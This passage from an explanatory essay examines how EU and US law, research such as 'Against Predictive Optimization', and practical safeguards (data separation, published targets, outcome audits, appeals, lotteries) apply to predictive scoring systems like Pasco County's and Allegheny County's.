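The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards setting out how companies should comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one of these standards as published. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly provided more time. If the French benefits fund's new score counts as high-risk AI, the fund could have until August 2030 to comply. Private systems already in use in December 2027 are exempt from the duties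 unless their design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether using an unchanged model for a new purpose would count as such a change.

### What American law leaves open

The United States has no general rule of purpose limitation. Instead, separate laws protect particular kinds of records:

- The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share personal records, but it does not cover counties, police departments or companies.
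- A federal law on school records usually requires parents' consent before a school shares them. But a school can treat the police officers who work there as school officials with an educational reason to see the records. If an officer then misuses them, the government can act against the school, but families cannot sue under that law.
- The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows companies to obtain credit reports only for certain purposes, such as lending, hiring and renting. It also requires them to tell people when a report has counted against them.

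A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test AI and write down its intended purpose and expected benefit before using it for high-impact decisions. Officials can grant waivers, and the memorandum does not bind local bodies such as Pasco's sheriff or Allegheny County.

Some states have filled part of the gap. California's privacy law limits larger companies to using data in ways compatible with the reason they collected it, but exempts government. Since January 2026, Texas has banned its public bodies from social scoring, in terms similar to the EU's. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect.

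These American and European rules generally don't require an organisation to show that its target measures what it cares about. The AI Act comes closest, because it will require providers of high-risk systems to record what a system is designed to optimise for and the reasoning behind their main design choices. But the record is for regulators, and the maker of a care-management score could truthfully write "cost" in it. In the United States, an employer has to show that a hiring test is related to the job, but only once someone has shown that the test screens out a protected group at a higher rate. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

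Discrimination law can also fail to cover unfair targets. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most such law protects only listed characteristics, such as skin colour. A score that penalised a newly invented category of people would be lawful if the category did not overlap with any of these characteristics.

### Is it wrong to judge people by their predicted future?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that when an organisation uses machine learning to predict someone's future and makes a decision about that person based on the prediction, regulators should presume the practice illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise. At present, critics have to prove that each new system does harm.

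Their argument applies even when the target is a good one. They imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age and instead licenses teenagers whose predicted risk of an accident is low. Everyone wants fewer accidents, and at first there are fewer. But the score depends on wealth and neighbourhood, so families move house to improve it. Teenagers who fail cannot find out why, and those who pass start to take more risks because they treat the official score as proof that they are safe drivers.

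The researchers found 47 real uses of such predictions and examined eight, including the care-management score and Allegheny County's screening tool. They looked for seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not show which action would help.
- The target may mismeasure what matters.
- The training data may come from different people or places.
- Some events are too hard to predict.
- Errors may fall more heavily on some groups.
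- People may have no real way to challenge a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They doubt that redesign is enough because a better target can directly fix only one of the flaws.

However, the evidence is partial or circumstantial in more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw. The researchers also chose the eight systems because their decisions have serious consequences, so lower-stakes uses may do better. They accept that a score needs less justification if it offers people an opportunity than if it imposes a burden, and less still if people can easily go elsewhere. In their view, switching from punishment to help therefore reduces the justification needed but doesn't eliminate it.

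Developers can sometimes meet that burden. The randomised trial in Colorado found that showing social workers a risk score reduced harm to children. This is the kind of evidence the researchers want, and medicines regulators already require something similar before a drug goes on sale.

### Don't people make mistakes too?

Defenders of scores reply that the alternative is usually a person's judgment, which is often worse. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces the evidence back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which Illinois prisoners would break parole by adding up 21 yes-or-no factors. His predictions did about as well as those of two prison psychiatrists, or better, even though only the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". Burgess hoped his method would make parole fairer and more generous. In a later review of 136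 comparisons between formulas and experts, mostly clinicians, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 46 percent and the experts in less than 6 percent.

Recht thinks this result is almost true by definition. If we judge predictions by average accuracy, the best method will be one that fits past averages. An expert may notice that a man who goes to the cinema every Friday has just broken his leg. Such cases matter a great deal to the person concerned, but they are too rare to affect the average much.

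Research on judges and algorithms, reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026), has had mixed results. One study estimated that at least a fifth of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants will miss court or reoffend if released. But another found that the recommendations of a widely used pretrial score produced more false positives than judges did on their own.

Even a score that outperforms judges may not be good enough to justify detaining anyone. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a survey that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The researchers concluded that no existing tool could pick out defendants dangerous enough to justify detention, so most people evidently consider jail very harmful. In the threshold formula a/(a + b), the harm of a needless detention, a, is so large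 that hardly anyone's predicted risk exceeds the threshold.

Comparing a model's errors with human errors is most persuasive when somebody has to make the decision anyway. Allegheny County's call screeners must decide which reports of neglect to investigate, with or without a score, whereas nobody in Pasco County had to decide which schoolchildren might become criminals.

### Comparing the safeguards

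| Safeguard | What it might have done in Pasco County | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal separation | Kept school records away from deputies | A new law or agreement can end it |
| Published target | Told parents that one D could put a child on the list | Does not show what happens to people on the list |
| Audit of outcomes | Revealed that visits led to fines and evictions | Comes after some of the harm |
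| A say for those scored | Let families object or correct mistakes | Costs staff time, and cannot work if the list is secret |
| Not building the score | Left no list to misuse | Leaves more to staff's own judgment |

Separation gives the best protection against a return to punishment, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the misuse. It works best when the organisation that could punish people never gets the data. Hello Baby's contracts limit what its partners share, but the county department that runs child protection also runs the programme. A landlord could do better by paying an independent adviser who keeps the notes, deletes them after a year and reports only how many tenants came. Similarly, the AI Act lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check a system for bias, but they may not pass the data on and must delete them once they have corrected the bias.

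Publishing a target takes little effort, and it lets outsiders spot a mismatch with the stated purpose. They could see from the French fund's documents, for example, that its search for errors left out underpayments. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) suggest that organisations also answer written questions about whether the task suits prediction at all. But Pasco's sheriff could have published both lists' criteria and still sent deputies to measure people's grass. An organisation therefore also needs to publish what it does to people with high scores.

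Many existing audits measure bias when they should measure outcomes. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, and Narayanan reports that such audits have become a selling point for the companies that make the tools. A tool that picked applicants by tossing a coin would pass a test for equal errors, because it would reject good candidates from every group at the same rate. Narayanan knows of no maker that has let outsiders test whether its tool can predict who will do a job well. One video-interview tool gave an applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. An audit of outcomes would compare what happened to the people a tool selected or flagged with what happened to similar people it did not. In Pasco County, even a count of how many listed children got a tutor and how many got a visit from deputies would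 have been revealing.

People can have a say by appealing against a single decision or by voting on whether to have the score, as in the citizens' panels that Kasy proposes. Appeals might have limited the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which parents had little chance to correct false accusations. But Narayanan notes that organisations resist appeals because handling them requires staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Wang and her colleagues found no satisfactory way to challenge a decision in any of the eight systems they studied. A vote is cheaper to run, but it protects a minority only if the majority cares what happens to that minority.

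An organisation that decides not to build a score still has to choose whom to help. Wang and her colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a basic standard, or simple public categories such as the age groups and occupations that determined who got COVID-19 vaccines first. Both are cruder than a good score, but anyone can understand them, and neither produces a ranking of individuals that someone else could misuse. The landlord could put up a notice about free debt advice and let tenants come forward. That would miss some tenants who were too ashamed to ask or did not yet know they were in trouble, but a new owner would not inherit a list of flagged tenants.
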